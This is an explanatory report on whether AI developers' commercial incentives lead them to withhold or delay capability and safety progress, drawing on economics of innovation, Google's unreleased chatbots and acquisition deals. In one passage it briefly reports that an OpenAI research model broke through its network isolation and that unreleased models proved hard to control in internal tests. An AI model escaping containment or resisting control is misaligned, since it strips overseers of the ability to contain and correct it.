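# Whether AI developers' incentives lead them to withhold or slow capability and safety progress

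## What counts as withheld or slowed progress

Companies that develop artificial intelligence choose when to train a new model, when to release it and which research results to publish. Those choices affect how quickly AI systems become more capable, how quickly researchers learn to keep them from doing harm, and how much money the companies make. Critics of older industries, such as tobacco and carmaking, have long accused firms of withholding findings that would hurt sales. People now ask whether the interests of AI developers, investors or other powerful groups delay progress or keep it secret.

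Profit gives AI companies conflicting incentives, so the profit motive alone doesn't show whether they withhold or slow progress. A frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability) can gain by being first, and the fear of coming second pushes firms into racing, which means developing as fast as they can. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's Charter expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

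The same developer can gain by waiting. A new model may mostly take sales from the firm's existing one, which weakens its motive to innovate (economists call this the replacement effect). A general slowdown may also preserve the firm's lead. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was then winning the race.

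A developer can also gain by building something and keeping it for itself. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), many AI researchers expected companies to keep any model that greatly speeds up AI research for their own use. Selling it would strengthen competitors. Serving it to the public would use computing power that could go into research; one participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. Rivals might also distil it by training their own model on its outputs.

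### Withholding and slowing

Withholding means keeping an existing result, model or safety measure from the public, rivals or outside researchers. Slowing means causing progress to arrive later than it would have without the incentive in question. Either can happen without the other, though people tend to treat them as the same thing.

A developer can withhold a model without slowing progress. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that in November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for over 150 years, and an OpenAI model had helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. The frontier, meaning the best that any system could do,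 had moved even though the public did not have these models. Internal deployment (use inside the company) could even speed the frontier up if developers also used such models to build their successors.

Slowing without withholding looks different. On 30 November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported. There was no finished model to keep from anyone; the work simply started later. (Amodei announced some withholding on the same day. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.)

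A developer that withholds research can slow others' progress without slowing its own. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay about unpublished work at the large developers, uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important safety research private for commercial reasons. A company that hoards a safety method can apply it to its own models, while every other laboratory has to rediscover the method or release models without it. Whether progress has slowed therefore depends on whether one means the firm's progress, the field's or the public's.

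### Three baselines for "slower"

Whether a developer has slowed progress depends on the baseline, and there are at least three possible baselines. Suppose a developer with an older product to protect releases a new model in September. It could have had the model ready in January if it had put all its resources into the job and skipped most testing. A similar firm with no older product to protect would have released it in April. Society would have done best with a release in December, because hospitals and banks needed the time to strengthen their computer systems. The developer was therefore eight months slower than was technically possible, five months slower than a similar firm with no older product, and three months faster than was best for society.

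Every firm shows some delay when measured against the technical baseline, because no firm progresses as fast as is technically possible. Each week of safety testing counts as a week of delay. The baseline is useful mainly as an outer bound, because a firm can't have held back something that nobody could yet build.

The definition of slowing compares a developer with a firm that lacks the interest in question, because this isolates the incentive's effect. Such a comparison is hard to observe. The nearest substitutes are a competitor without the older product, the same company before it acquired the interest, or internal documents in which managers weigh that interest. A fair comparison removes only the particular interest and leaves the funds, staff and rivals unchanged, since a developer with no profit motive at all might never have raised the money to train the model. The delay measured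 this way can be negative, meaning that the interest made progress arrive sooner.

The social baseline requires a judgement about benefits and dangers, and informed people disagree widely about these. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for a slower pace but calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills think companies should stop training new models entirely. Readers who disagree about this can still agree on whether a company's interest caused a delay, but they will disagree on whether to object to it, because the delay can also serve the public's interest.

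Slowing one company is different from slowing the frontier. If a rival reaches the same capability in the same month, a single developer's delay hardly affects when the capability arrives, though it changes who gets there. A delay by the leading developer slows the frontier more. Amodei concedes the converse when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

### Capability progress and safety progress

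Capability progress is improvement in what AI systems can do. Safety progress is improvement in understanding, preventing or limiting the harm they can do. Some work is clearly one or the other. For example, a developer might use an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, to check whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer learns about a danger, but the test adds little to the model's abilities.

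Much other work counts as both capability and safety progress. The standard example, which *On closed-door AI safety research* also uses, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they preferred. Researchers intended RLHF to make models do what people want, but it also turned language models into usable chatbots, which made the developers money and funded more capability research. People still disagree about whether RLHF was a net gain for safety. Methods that stop a model from cheating on its training objective also count as both, since a model that doesn't cheat is safer and a better product.

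This overlap probably won't shrink. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and RLHF belongs to that stage. So when a developer declines to publish a safety method, outsiders can't tell whether it is responsibly keeping a capability boost out of circulation, wants the boost for itself, or both.

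### The parties and what they stand to gain

An incumbent is a firm or group that already profits from the way things are. It is often defending a rent, which is income beyond what it needs to stay in the business, usually owed to market or political power. The owner of a taxi licence earns a rent if the licence is valuable only because the city issues so few. Ordinary profit isn't a rent, because investors won't risk their money without some return. It isn't clear that frontier developers earn large rents yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, gives the company's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter of 2026 as 11%, in a period when it was losing ground to OpenAI.

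Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have the most direct control because each makes its own decisions about training runs, releases and publications.

Investors want a return, which usually means growth soon, but their formal power varies. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, but the buyers got no voice in how the company is run, according to a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Shareholders like these can press the company only through its share price and its need for more money.

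**Chip and cloud suppliers** sell the computing power that training requires. Anthropic's prospectus lists dependence on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Major cloud providers also sell their own AI models, and could favour them in pricing or access to computing. Suppliers therefore gain when the industry as a whole moves quickly, but may also gain when one customer is slow. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, according to prospectus figures reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A company with fixed bills that large, and income that depends on how much customers use its models, has a strong reason to keep selling.

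**Groups outside the industry** include workers whose jobs AI might replace, copyright owners, older industries, people who live near data centres, and governments. They can't simply decide to postpone a training run, but they can seek laws, licensing rules and court orders, or oppose the electricity connections that data centres need.

### What evidence of interested delay has to show

A claim that some party delayed progress for its own benefit has four parts, and each needs support:

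1. The work existed, or was feasible at the time.
2. The party was able to delay it.
3. The party gained from the delay, or expected to.
4. Innocent explanations, such as cost, unreliability or danger, do not suffice.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a good test case. The work was feasible, since training had been due to begin in November, and the decision was the company's to make. The dispute is over whether Anthropic gained from the delay. Amodei described the setbacks in launching models as costly. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, saw an attempt to handicap competitors. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his charge that Anthropic was lobbying for a law covering any model trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use, so that the burden would fall on small firms as well.

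Even if Sacks is right about the lobbying, the gain he describes would come from the law, because the six-week delay by itself gives Google and OpenAI more time. Amodei offered an innocent explanation, saying that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company would use it to improve security and alignment (getting a model's behaviour to match human values and intentions). No public evidence shows this to be false. So Anthropic did slow its own work, but the case for self-interested delay fails for now on the third and fourth parts.

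Company statements are good evidence for the first two parts, because a firm that announces a pause admits that it had something to pause. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. Statements are much weaker evidence of motive. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) gives the example of a social media company that publishes a successful attempt to curb hate speech, where outsiders can't tell whether it was the first attempt or only the first that worked.

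A prospectus deserves somewhat more trust, since a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. But these documents need careful reading. The reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 makes Anthropic look unable to afford to wait, but Mowshowitz attributes the loss to an accounting revaluation of notes as the company's stock rose, and finds that cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion. He also read the prospectus as ruling out any slowing of the frontier by Anthropic alone, but five weeks later Amodei announced the delay as a unilateral step.

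Outside checks could make company statements more reliable, and developers have begun to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that these embedded evaluators have received the employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

Leaks are most useful for showing that unreleased work exists, which is what outsiders are least able to find out for themselves. Without Mills's sources, outsiders would largely be guessing about the gap between internal and public models. But leaks seldom establish why a developer withheld something. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is a fear about future decisions. They also said the unreleased models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, which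 is an innocent explanation for not releasing them. Staff accounts can also conflict. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites one OpenAI researcher who says the company publishes most of its research relevant to extinction-level risks, and a former employee who met resistance to publishing such work. Both may be describing their own projects accurately.

Court filings and other records that companies are legally forced to hand over are the best evidence of whether a company gained and whether there is an innocent explanation, because they can contain what managers wrote to each other before they faced scrutiny. These records tend to come late, however. General Motors knew that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags, according to a memorandum from a 2014 hearing that the same essay cites. It recalled the cars ten years after the problem emerged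 and eventually paid compensation for 124 deaths. Such records also exist only where somebody sues or investigates, so their absence is weak evidence about AI developers, whose important decisions are mostly recent.

Statistics can compare many firms or many years, which no single document can do, and so help estimate how a firm would behave without the incentive in question. But test scores for public models only track releases, so a flat stretch could mean that progress has slowed or that developers have stopped releasing their best work. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes tracking how often developers publish safety papers compared with other papers. This would be useful, but outsiders don't know how much safety research the companies do, and a falling share of safety papers would fit hoarding about as well as it would fit staff being too busy to write up their work. According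 to the essay, lack of time is one of the ordinary reasons behind most unpublished safety work today.

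## Protecting profits from an existing product

The simplest economic reason to expect a firm to hold back a better product is that it already makes good money from a worse one. Suppose an incumbent will earn $60 million from its old product over the next few years. It has a new product ready that would earn $100 million but would replace all sales of the old one, and the launch would cost $45 million. Launching would raise the firm's earnings by only $40 million, which is less than the launch cost, so the firm holds the new product back. A newcomer with the same product and nothing else to sell would launch it, because it would make $55 million after paying for the launch.

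The economist Jean Tirole named this the replacement effect, but the argument comes from Arrow (1962), *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, which considers inventions that make an existing good cheaper to produce. Suppose buyers take 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist does best by charging 80, which sells 20 units and earns a profit of 400. If an invention cuts the unit cost to 50, the best price falls to 75, and the monopolist sells 25 units and earns 625. The invention is therefore worth 225 to the monopolist. An outsider with the same invention could license it to competing firms. Competition has already pushed their price down to 60, where buyers take 40 units, so the outsider can charge a royalty of 10 per unit and collect 400.

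With a bigger invention, the gap is larger in money but smaller in proportion. If the unit cost drops from 60 to 10, the monopolist gains 1,625 and the outsider 2,025. The difference is the monopolist's old profit of 400, and Arrow proved that the gap never exceeds this old profit. Comparing the old product's profit with what the new one would bring therefore gives a rough idea of how strongly the replacement effect acts on a firm. Revenue can be misleading, since a firm that sells a lot at cost has no profit to protect.

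Arrow's result also depends on his assumption that only the monopolist could invent, and this condition matters a lot for AI. He considered a temporary monopoly, which new firms can break with their own innovations, "more nearly competitive than monopolistic".

### When a rival might launch first

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that condition in 1982, and the incumbent's sums came out differently. (Gilbert later set their result beside its critics in a survey, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006).) Go back to the first example and suppose that a rival will launch an equivalent product if the incumbent doesn't. The old product stays on sale and competes with the new one, so the rival earns 60 and the incumbent keeps 25. After subtracting the launch cost, the possible outcomes are:

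| What happens | Incumbent | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches | 60 | 0 |
| Incumbent launches first and keeps the rival out | 55 | 0 |
| Rival launches first | 25 | 15 |

The incumbent would still prefer that nobody launch, but that is no longer possible, so it is better off launching and getting 55 than letting the rival launch and getting 25. It would even outbid the rival for the right to be first, paying up to 75 (100 less 25), while the rival would pay at most 60. The incumbent would pay 15 more because a single seller earns 100, while two competing sellers earn 85 between them.

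In this example, even a fairly modest threat of a rival launching is enough to make the incumbent release its product. If the chance of a rival launching is q, the incumbent can expect 60 − 35q from waiting. Once q passes one in seven, that is less than the 55 it can expect from launching. But q has to pass four in seven before the incumbent values being first more highly than the rival does.

Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, objected that spending more on research raises a firm's chance of making a discovery but doesn't guarantee it. In her model, the incumbent spends less than the challenger because it keeps earning its old profits until someone succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. Gilbert accepts this where the new product would make the old one obsolete. Where the old product remains a close substitute, he says, it is easy to construct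 plausible cases in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the challenger's rate.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, found another flaw in the pre-emption result, which holds only if firms cannot transfer patents. If they can, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race, and an incumbent that still wants the technology has to negotiate with the winner, perhaps buying the technology only to shelve the product.

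AI developers mostly lack the kind of patent that lets a firm exclude rivals in Gilbert and Newbery's model. Launching a chatbot first gives a developer a head start and customers, but it doesn't stop others from training their own. This weakens the motive to pre-empt. It also means the incumbent can still launch after a rival has, when it has less profit to protect because most of the old profit is gone whatever it does. In the example, it has 25 left to protect instead of 60, and a late launch pays if it raises the firm's total earnings above 70.

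Arrow was writing about cheaper ways to make an existing product, but a chatbot is a new product. A firm with two products can sell the better one to customers who will pay for it and the older one to everybody else. An AI developer does roughly this when it keeps a cheap older model on sale beside an expensive new one. Gilbert describes models in which a monopolist gains more from a new product than a newcomer would because it can sell both, and *Product Innovation Incentives* reaches a similar result in one setting when the new product is of higher quality than the old. The replacement effect is most dependable where the new product makes the old one obsolete and the old one was very profitable.

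### What other industries show

In theory, an incumbent may have reason to innovate either more or less. The best-known broad evidence on which effect usually dominates is *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), which found that innovation rises as competition increases from a low level, then falls as competition becomes intense (an inverted U). The working-paper version (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2002) tested this on patents that British firms took out in the United States.

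Their explanation depends on how closely matched the firms in an industry are. Closely matched firms earn little when competition is fierce, so each has a strong reason to pull ahead. A firm that is well behind may not try to catch up, because fierce competition also shrinks the profit it would make by doing so. When competition is mild, most industries consist of closely matched firms, so more competition increases innovation. As competition grows, leaders pull away and more industries contain a discouraged laggard, until further competition reduces innovation overall.

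However, a count of patents can't show whether or why a firm held back a finished product. The most useful study on that question is *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017), which covers hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998, when desktop computers went from 5.25-inch drives to 3.5-inch ones. Everyone in the industry knew the smaller drive was coming, but firms started making it at different times. Over the industry's successive changes of drive size, only about half of the established makers switched to the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

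Igami estimated how readily buyers swapped one size of drive for the other, then what each size cost to make, and then what one-off cost of switching would best explain when firms entered, switched and quit. He could then rerun this model of the industry with one motive removed. In an earlier draft under the same title, Igami (2013) reports results for 259 firm-years (a firm-year is one firm observed for one year). The gap between the share of newcomers and the share of incumbents that had adopted the new drive averaged 10.32 percentage points over the first half of the period.

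To remove the replacement effect, he hypothetically split each incumbent into a company that made only old drives and an independent venture that could make new ones. The gap fell by 5.05 points, to 5.27. When he instead removed the motive to pre-empt rivals, the gap rose by 6.13 points, to 16.45. In the draft, then, both forces were large, and the motive to pre-empt rivals was slightly stronger. The published paper attributes at least 57% of the gap to the replacement effect.

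Igami's estimates don't support the popular alternative explanation that big old firms are simply clumsy, at least in net terms. Incumbents paid less than half as much to switch as newcomers paid to enter, although the newcomers' figure includes the expense of setting up a business. All of these estimates depend on the model being about right, and it assumes, among other things, that firms foresaw demand and production costs perfectly.

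Two of the study's findings bear on AI. First, incumbents were slow to launch the new drive even though the industry was competitive, with 178 firms over 23 years. The one-in-seven threshold in the worked example is therefore too reassuring as a general rule. Launching the new drive didn't keep rivals out, and the old drives kept earning money for years, so incumbents had profits to protect despite the competition. Second, delay wasn't always bad for society. In one of the draft's simulations, a broad patent on the new drive, announced in advance, raised total welfare by about 0.5% because fewer firms paid to develop the same thing.

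### Google's unreleased chatbots

The leading AI example is Google, which had a chatbot before ChatGPT and a very large business that a chatbot might damage. According to Mezha.Media, Google engineer Daniel De Freitas began building a program that could imitate human conversation around 2018, and Noam Shazeer from the company's AI research side later joined him. Google published a paper on their chatbot, Meena, in early 2020. According to 9to5Google (2023), the team wanted a limited release like the one OpenAI had given its early language model GPT-2, but Google's leadership refused, saying that Meena did not meet the company's AI principles. In May 2021 Google announced a successor, LaMDA, and said it hoped to use better conversational abilities in its Assistant, Search and Workspace products. LaMDA was still not generally available when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

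Most press coverage of Google's reasons for holding back its chatbot goes back to a single *Wall Street Journal* article from March 2023, which relied on people familiar with the matter. Other outlets emphasized different parts of that article, but their reports count as the same account. Business Insider's *Two Google engineers built a ChatGPT-like AI chatbot years ago* (2023) put safety concerns in the headline. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* stressed executives' fear for Google's reputation and for a search advertising business worth over $200 billion. TipRanks' digest, *Google stalled release of chatbot 'for years,' WSJ reports*, gives worry about reputation and search advertising as the reason for the stalled release, and safety and fairness standards as the reason executives wouldn't put the chatbot into Google Assistant.

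Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, gave a separate account under his own name in Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. He names public relations worries and the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had embarrassed the company by posting offensive messages, as the key obstacles, and doesn't include search advertising among them.

A chatbot could hurt Google's search business, though. Google earns money when people look through results and click on advertisements, and a person who gets a complete answer has less reason to do either. Someone quoted in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* says that Google doesn't "inherently want you" to just get the answer. At the time, ChatGPT carried no advertisements and couldn't access the internet.

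TheWrap's commentary also predicted that a competitor on the market would make it risky for Google to wait for the perfect business model, and that ChatGPT would draw criticism that would otherwise have been aimed at Google. By early 2023 Microsoft had a chatbot in its Bing search engine and Google was preparing its own, Bard, whose debut Search Engine Land describes as rushed and damaging to the company's reputation. Google still kept Bard somewhat separate from Search. In March 2023 the head of Bard told employees that it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search", as reported by Mollman (2023) in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*. A month later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview that Search would get chatbot capabilities too. Meyer (2023), in *It's time for Sundar Pichai to step up and be more clear*, found the interview frustratingly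 short on ambition. According to Axios' *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024), Google had been the more cautious company, but OpenAI's success made Google's leaders and investors feel they had no choice but to speed up.

This case meets at least part of the four-part standard for interested delay. The work existed. Google had published on Meena, and Big Technology describes the internal chatbot as equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better. But a good internal demonstration doesn't show that a service can withstand millions of people trying to break it. Google's leaders also had the power to delay the work, and they did.

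The evidence on the third part, whether Google expected to gain, is decent but secondhand. The *Journal*'s sources said executives feared for search advertising, and that fear made commercial sense. An internal forecast of the advertising revenue Google would lose to a chatbot, along with a manager's decision based on it, would settle the question.

The fourth part of the case is harder to make because there are good innocent explanations. Early chatbots made things up and could be goaded into saying vile things, and Google had published principles that it would have looked foolish ignoring. Google dropped its caution within months of ChatGPT's release, when chatbots were still unreliable, but that doesn't show whether it had been protecting profits or worrying about safety. A firm protecting its advertising would stop holding back once a rival had put the advertising at risk anyway, and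 a firm sincerely worried about safety might do the same for fear of losing the market.

Microsoft offers a slightly better test. Tay had embarrassed Microsoft itself, so if the memory of that failure were the main obstacle, Microsoft should have been at least as cautious as Google. Instead, it put a chatbot into Bing, which had a small share of the search market and therefore much less advertising revenue to lose. This suggests that search profits mattered at Google, but the evidence is limited because Microsoft also moved after ChatGPT had shown that the public would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes.

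Concern for reputation, which appears in nearly every version of the story, works much like Arrow's replacement effect but is distinct from it, because the new product need not take any sales from the old one. A wrong answer does little harm to a little-known company, but one from Google damages the trust that brings people to Google Search. An incumbent can therefore hold back a product out of self-interest even if it doesn't expect the product to compete with its existing ones.

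Google's existing business probably contributed to the delay, but it has not been shown to be the main cause. The length of the delay depends on the baseline. The upper bound is the almost three years between the Meena paper and ChatGPT. Measured against the release by OpenAI, the closest comparison to a Google without search advertising, the delay was only a few months. That probably understates it, because Google seems to have had a usable model earlier and might have launched it in 2021 if it had no search business. Google withheld the product much more than the knowledge, since it published the Meena research but declined to let the public use the model.

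### Whether the effect still binds

In 2020 Google could reasonably think that if it didn't release a chatbot, nobody would for a while. It is hard to imagine a frontier developer thinking this in late 2026. According to the insiders who spoke to Mills, OpenAI and Anthropic each had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, so each had good reason to suspect that the other could launch at any time. Observers didn't tell a simple story about who was winning, either. Karpf had Anthropic ahead in September, while Mowshowitz had it losing ground to OpenAI over the same quarter. (Both can be true, but a firm in that position can't count on keeping its customers while it waits.)

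A short lead over rivals limits how much profit a firm can protect by holding back a new model. Suppose its old model earns 5 units of profit a month, and in six months a rival will release a better one that takes all of its customers. Holding back the successor protects at most 30 units. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also threaten this profit. Once a free model does what last year's paid model did, the paid model's owner has to cut its price or lose customers. This pressure is weaker the further free models lag behind paid ones.

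Companies that sell little besides AI also have only modest profits to protect. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin is 11%, so it has much less profit to defend per dollar of sales than a firm with a secure monopoly would. It also has to pay its suppliers, and a new model that brings in more usage helps it do that even if it takes all of the old model's customers.

If the replacement effect were driving today's delays, one would expect them mainly at companies with large older businesses, such as Google with search and Meta with social media advertising. But the best-documented delays of autumn 2026 were at Anthropic, which postponed a training run by at least six weeks, and OpenAI, which stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. Neither company has an older business of that kind to protect. Both sell older models, but a company that wanted to protect those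 sales could train the new model and not release it, without giving up weeks of training. These are only a few cases, and companies that delay for commercial reasons are unlikely to announce it.

The effect could still be influencing how Google uses its models, rather than how good it makes them. A company can train models as fast as its rivals and still be slow to use them where they would replace a page of advertisements. Search is much more like the old disk drives than last year's language model is, because it keeps earning for years after a substitute appears. Igami's incumbents delayed despite having plenty of competitors. If AI companies are doing the same, it would probably show in how they design search pages and place advertisements.

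A developer with a long lead might also slow down even if it has no existing product to protect. Gilbert describes models of research races in which past work continues to help the leader, so it can spend less and rely on what it already knows while the followers work harder. In other models, a leader that is far enough ahead only has to block its rivals from overtaking it. Outsiders would have trouble telling that such a leader was moving more slowly than it could, because it would still be ahead. But this behavior requires a secure lead, which a frontier developer doesn't have if its rivals are only a few months behind.

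## Holding back a rival through purchase, investment or supply

An incumbent that can't beat a newcomer to market may be able to buy the newcomer's technology and shelve it, or deliberately leave it unused. Suppose that in the earlier example only the newcomer has the invention. If the newcomer launches, it makes $15 million and the incumbent keeps $25 million. If nobody launches, the incumbent makes $60 million. The incumbent would therefore pay up to $35 million for the invention, and the newcomer would accept anything over $15 million. After buying the invention, the incumbent would earn $55 million by launching it and $60 million by shelving it, so it chooses to shelve it. Both firms end up richer than if they had competed, and customers don't get the product.

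Buying an invention to shelve it only makes sense in certain markets. An incumbent with its own version of the invention would rather launch first, because it then makes 55 without paying anyone, while buying and shelving would leave it with less than 45. Shelving also stops being worthwhile if there is a second newcomer, because keeping both inventions off the market would cost at least another 15, and shelving earns only 5 more than launching. If the first firm to launch still keeps the others out, the incumbent does better to buy one invention and launch it.

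### Drugs, patents and inventors

The best evidence that firms do this comes from the drug industry. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) tracked more than 16,000 drug projects over two and a half decades, including after their developers were bought. It counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, on sale or in development, that treated the same kind of disease by the same mechanism. Drugs that went to an overlapping buyer were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than drugs that went to other buyers, though the two groups had looked alike before the sale. The paper estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year, were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer meant to end the project to prevent future competition.

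Figures like these can't directly show a buyer's motive, so much of the paper tests other explanations. The pattern also holds for companies with a single drug, which suggests it isn't just the result of buyers keeping the best of several projects. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and those who did became no more productive, which counts against the idea that buyers wanted the scientists. The drop in development was concentrated where few other drugs competed and where the buyer's own patent had a long time to run, so the buyer had more profit to protect. Purchases in which the two companies' drugs overlapped also bunched just below the price at which US law requires a buyer to notify the competition authorities.

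Some of the terminations may have happened because a buyer who knows the disease well is quicker to spot a drug that won't work, but there is no obvious reason this would depend on how long the buyer's patent had left. The harm to society is less certain. The hope of selling to a big firm encourages people to start drug projects, and Cunningham and colleagues call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous.

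A firm can patent an invention it never means to use, so that nobody else can use it either. *Win, lose or draw?* (Walsh, 2016) drew on a survey of American inventors about their "triadic" patents, which cover inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan. Owners had commercialised 55% of them. Another 17% were unused and at least partly meant to pre-empt others, but only 3% were purely pre-emptive. Failed inventions were more common than pre-emptive ones. So most unused patents aren't suppressed breakthroughs. Even a patent held purely to block rivals may cover something worse than the product the firm already sells.

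The survey also linked pre-emptive non-use to more competition, whereas the killed drugs were mostly in markets with little competition. This may be because a patent can keep out many rivals at once, while an incumbent has to buy start-ups one by one.

AI developers rely much less on patents than drug companies do, and more on people who know how to train large models. Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023), in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, describe how an incumbent could hire an inventor and leave the inventor's idea unused. In a numerical example with the same structure as their model, launching the idea costs 45, which is less than the 60 it would earn a newcomer but more than the 40 it would add to the incumbent's earnings. The incumbent therefore offers the inventor higher pay than the newcomer can, and doesn't implement the idea.

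In a study of the job histories of more than 760,000 American inventors, those who joined a large, old firm (more than 20 years old, with more than 1,000 employees) earned 12.6% more than those who joined a young one, but their innovative output fell by 6% to 11%. The share of inventors working at such large, old firms rose from 48% in 2000 to about 57% in 2016.

The pay and output figures fit the model, but they don't show that any particular idea was shelved. A large firm may keep more of its inventions secret, put an inventor to work on something that takes longer to patent, or pay well for reasons unrelated to strategy. The paper does rule out at least one innocent explanation, that large firms promote their inventors into management. *Defensive Hiring* (2025) is more explicit that the tactic would slow a whole economy only if the supply of research labour is inelastic, meaning that higher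 pay attracts few additional researchers. If a newcomer can easily find someone just as good as the person an incumbent hired, the newcomer loses little.

That condition probably holds better for frontier AI than for most industries, because few people have run a large training effort. But California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements, so a researcher whose work goes unused can leave and start a company. Several frontier developers began roughly that way.

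### Deals that take the staff and leave the company

In 2024 and 2025 large technology companies made a series of deals in which they licensed a start-up's technology and hired its leaders, along with many of its staff, without buying the company. Press reports put the price at about $650 million for Inflection, $2.7 billion for Character.AI and $2.4 billion for Windsurf. Such a deal can remove a rival while attracting less scrutiny than a merger. (Scrutiny is light anyway: Letina (2024), in *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond*, notes that authorities hardly ever challenge purchases of start-ups.)

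| Start-up | Deal | The start-up afterwards | Its leaders afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi | Microsoft, March 2024 | Kept Pi online but turned to selling AI to businesses | Ran Microsoft's consumer AI |
| Adept, which built agents (AI programs that operate other software) | Amazon, June 2024 | Gave up building its own general models | Built agents at Amazon |
| Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters | Google, August 2024 | Kept the service but left the race to train large models | Returned to Google, where Noam Shazeer helped lead its Gemini models |
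| Windsurf, a tool for writing software | Google, July 2025 | Cognition, another start-up, bought the rest of the company | Worked on Google's coding tools |

None of these cases looks much like a discontinued drug project. The products mostly survived in some form, and the people went on doing similar work with more computing power. Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had built Meena at Google, and by the time they returned, the company was racing to release chatbots.

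In three of the four cases, an independent attempt to train general models did end. Whether this slowed progress depends on what would have happened otherwise, and the start-ups might well have run out of money. Adept said at the time that continuing would have meant focusing much of its attention on fundraising. The UK's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger but cleared it in September 2024, partly because Inflection was not a strong competitor. The deals probably reduced the number of independent developers without delaying any particular capability by much. Their effect on research that didn't interest the large companies is harder to judge, because nobody knows what projects Adept or Inflection would have started if they had stayed independent.

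### The claim that Microsoft starved OpenAI

A company that invests in a rival and also supplies it can also hold it back by rationing what it supplies. In October 2025 eleven ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in a federal court in California, accusing it of doing this to OpenAI. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2025), in *Bryant v. Microsoft*, describes a partnership in which Microsoft had invested about $13 billion. OpenAI could buy cloud computing only from Microsoft, which took 20% of OpenAI's revenue and could use OpenAI's technology in its own products. The subscribers say that Microsoft refused to expand OpenAI's supply of computing while it prepared Copilot, its own AI assistant. They allege that this kept prices high and made ChatGPT slower and less capable than it would have been.

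OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2024 that a shortage of computing capacity was delaying products. It was part of the reason OpenAI couldn't release on time a version of ChatGPT's voice feature that it had already demonstrated, which could respond to what a phone's camera captured. But the shortage doesn't show that the supplier caused it on purpose, and advanced chips were scarce across the industry.

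The subscribers cite what they call a natural experiment as evidence that the contract was the cause. On 10 June 2025, Reuters reported that OpenAI would start buying computing from Google. The same day, Altman announced an 80% price cut for OpenAI's o3 model. Developers would now pay $2 instead of $10 for every million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) they sent to the model. The subscribers argue that only the exclusive contract had stopped OpenAI from charging competitive prices.

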